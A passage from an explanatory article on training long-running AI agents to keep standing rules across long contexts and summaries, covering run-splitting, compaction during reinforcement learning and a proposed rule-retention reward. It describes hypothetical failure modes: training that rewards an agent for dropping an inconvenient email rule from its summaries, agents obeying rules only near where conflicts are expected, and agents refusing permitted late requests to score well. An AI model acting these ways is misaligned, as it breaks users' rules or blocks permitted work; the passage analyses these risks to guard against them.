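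When a run is too long for the model's context, the developer can train on it in pieces. Liu and colleagues start every piece with the task description and the paper the agent must reproduce, then add a stretch of the run that overlaps with the previous piece. After imitation training on these pieces, KLong's average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and its score rose from 38.6% to 55.9%.

If the task description contains the rule, the rule appears near the start of a short context in every piece. This matches products that keep standing instructions outside the summary, but the agent never practises finding a rule 125,000 tokens back. Splitting also saves less time than a late start because it requires generating the full run first.

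To reduce the training needed, Dang and colleagues train on short openings first, and then only on the continuations to which the partly trained model assigns the highest probability. This raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126, and using half the long examples still gave 122. The same selection could weaken rule adherence. The model probably assigns a low probability to a run in which three permitted routes fail, so the filter might remove exactly the histories that the office agent needs to train on.

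### Putting compaction inside training

Training episodes can include compaction, so that the model writes a summary, continues from it and learns from the result. CompactionRL, the method of Li and colleagues, assigns the final task score to both the summaries and the agent's actions, and allows up to three compactions per episode. A 106-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8% to 66.4% on software repair tasks and from 21.3% to 26.2% on terminal tasks. Without training on the summaries, it reached 64.5% and 21.7%. The full training took 1,472 processor-hours.

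The summaries also became somewhat more faithful. A judge model rated how well they preserved requirements and constraints, giving an average of 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.67 after training without compaction. But the request for a summary repeats the original task, so the model didn't have to find an opening rule far back in the context. Most coding requirements also help define success, so rewarding task success encourages the model to keep them.

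The email rule is different because following it can stop the agent from completing the task. Suppose one summary keeps the rule, so the agent reports the missing date and scores 0. Another summary omits the rule, so the agent emails the supplier and scores 1. Training would then teach the model to omit the rule from its summaries, unless the penalty for outside emails is large enough.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. They compare what the model would do after the summary with what it would have done with the context that the summary replaced. For a summary $m$, the distortion is

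$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}_j)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_j)\big)\right]$$

where $\tilde{c}_j$ is the context with the summary and $c_j$ the one with the earlier text. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the sum covers every token the agent writes until the next compaction. Summaries with less distortion earn more reward, and a second term trains the agent's later actions to match those it would take with the earlier text.

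Compared with training on task reward alone, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58.2% to 62.8% on a research benchmark and from 46.8% to 51.1% on software repairs, without extra episodes. The reward for summaries did little by itself (56.7% and 47.9%), so the gain depended on combining the two rewards.

RECAP would still miss the office agent's problem if the rule came in a message that the program summarises. In the experiments, the program keeps the task instruction word for word. Suppose the summary after step 100 drops the email rule. The agent has no reason to email a supplier before the next compaction at step 190, so its behaviour barely changes and the distortion stays low. At step 190, the method compares the new summary with a context that has already lost the rule. By step 250, neither comparison has penalised the omission. The method also preserves bad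 behaviour, because it trains the agent to imitate what it would have done with the full text in view, even if that breaks the rule.

A developer could reward the summary for keeping rules directly:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda I - \mu\,\frac{\text{rules missing from the summaries}}{\text{rules that should be there}}$$

The $\lambda I$ term is Shen's penalty for breaking a rule. The last term is a new penalty, scaled by $\mu$, that would penalise the omission at step 100 even if no conflict followed. It requires a list of the rules in force, which is easy to provide in a written scenario but must be updated when a user withdraws a rule. This reward is only a proposal, and neither Li and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues use one like it. Li and colleagues deliberately avoid scoring summaries separately, because a hand-made measure may not reflect what the agent needs later. Where the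 software can recognise a rule and pin it outside the summary, the agent doesn't need this training.

| Substitute | Main saving | What the agent still doesn't practise | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | Generating most of the run | Avoiding early mistakes | Terminal and coding agents; a proposal for stated rules |
| Neutral padding | Generating the long history | Pressure, its own record, summaries | Style instructions over ten turns; a proposal for rules under pressure |
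| Splitting | Processing very long contexts | Using a distant rule | Task success |
| Compaction in training | Processing very long contexts | Using a distant rule in the original text | Task success; a proposal for rewarding kept rules |

### Where the conflicts fall

All these methods could teach the agent when to expect a conflict. If every long training episode has its conflict in the last ten steps, an agent that follows rules only when a job looks nearly finished would score as well as one that follows them throughout. Late starts are especially likely to teach this timing, because every action that counts towards the update comes shortly before or after a conflict.

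The curriculum for multi-turn questions avoids a similar problem, overfitting to the longest conversations, by ending with a stage of random lengths. A developer could likewise vary an episode's length and the position of its conflict independently. Some episodes should have several conflicts and others none. With saved histories, this takes fairly little compute, because one run can supply several starting points. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* keeps up to three starting points per run.

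Some of the late requests should also be ones the rules permit. If the manager has approved one supplier, the office agent should email that supplier at step 250 without hesitation. If every late request were forbidden, the agent could learn to refuse anything unusual late in a run, and a test that counted only violations would give it a perfect score.
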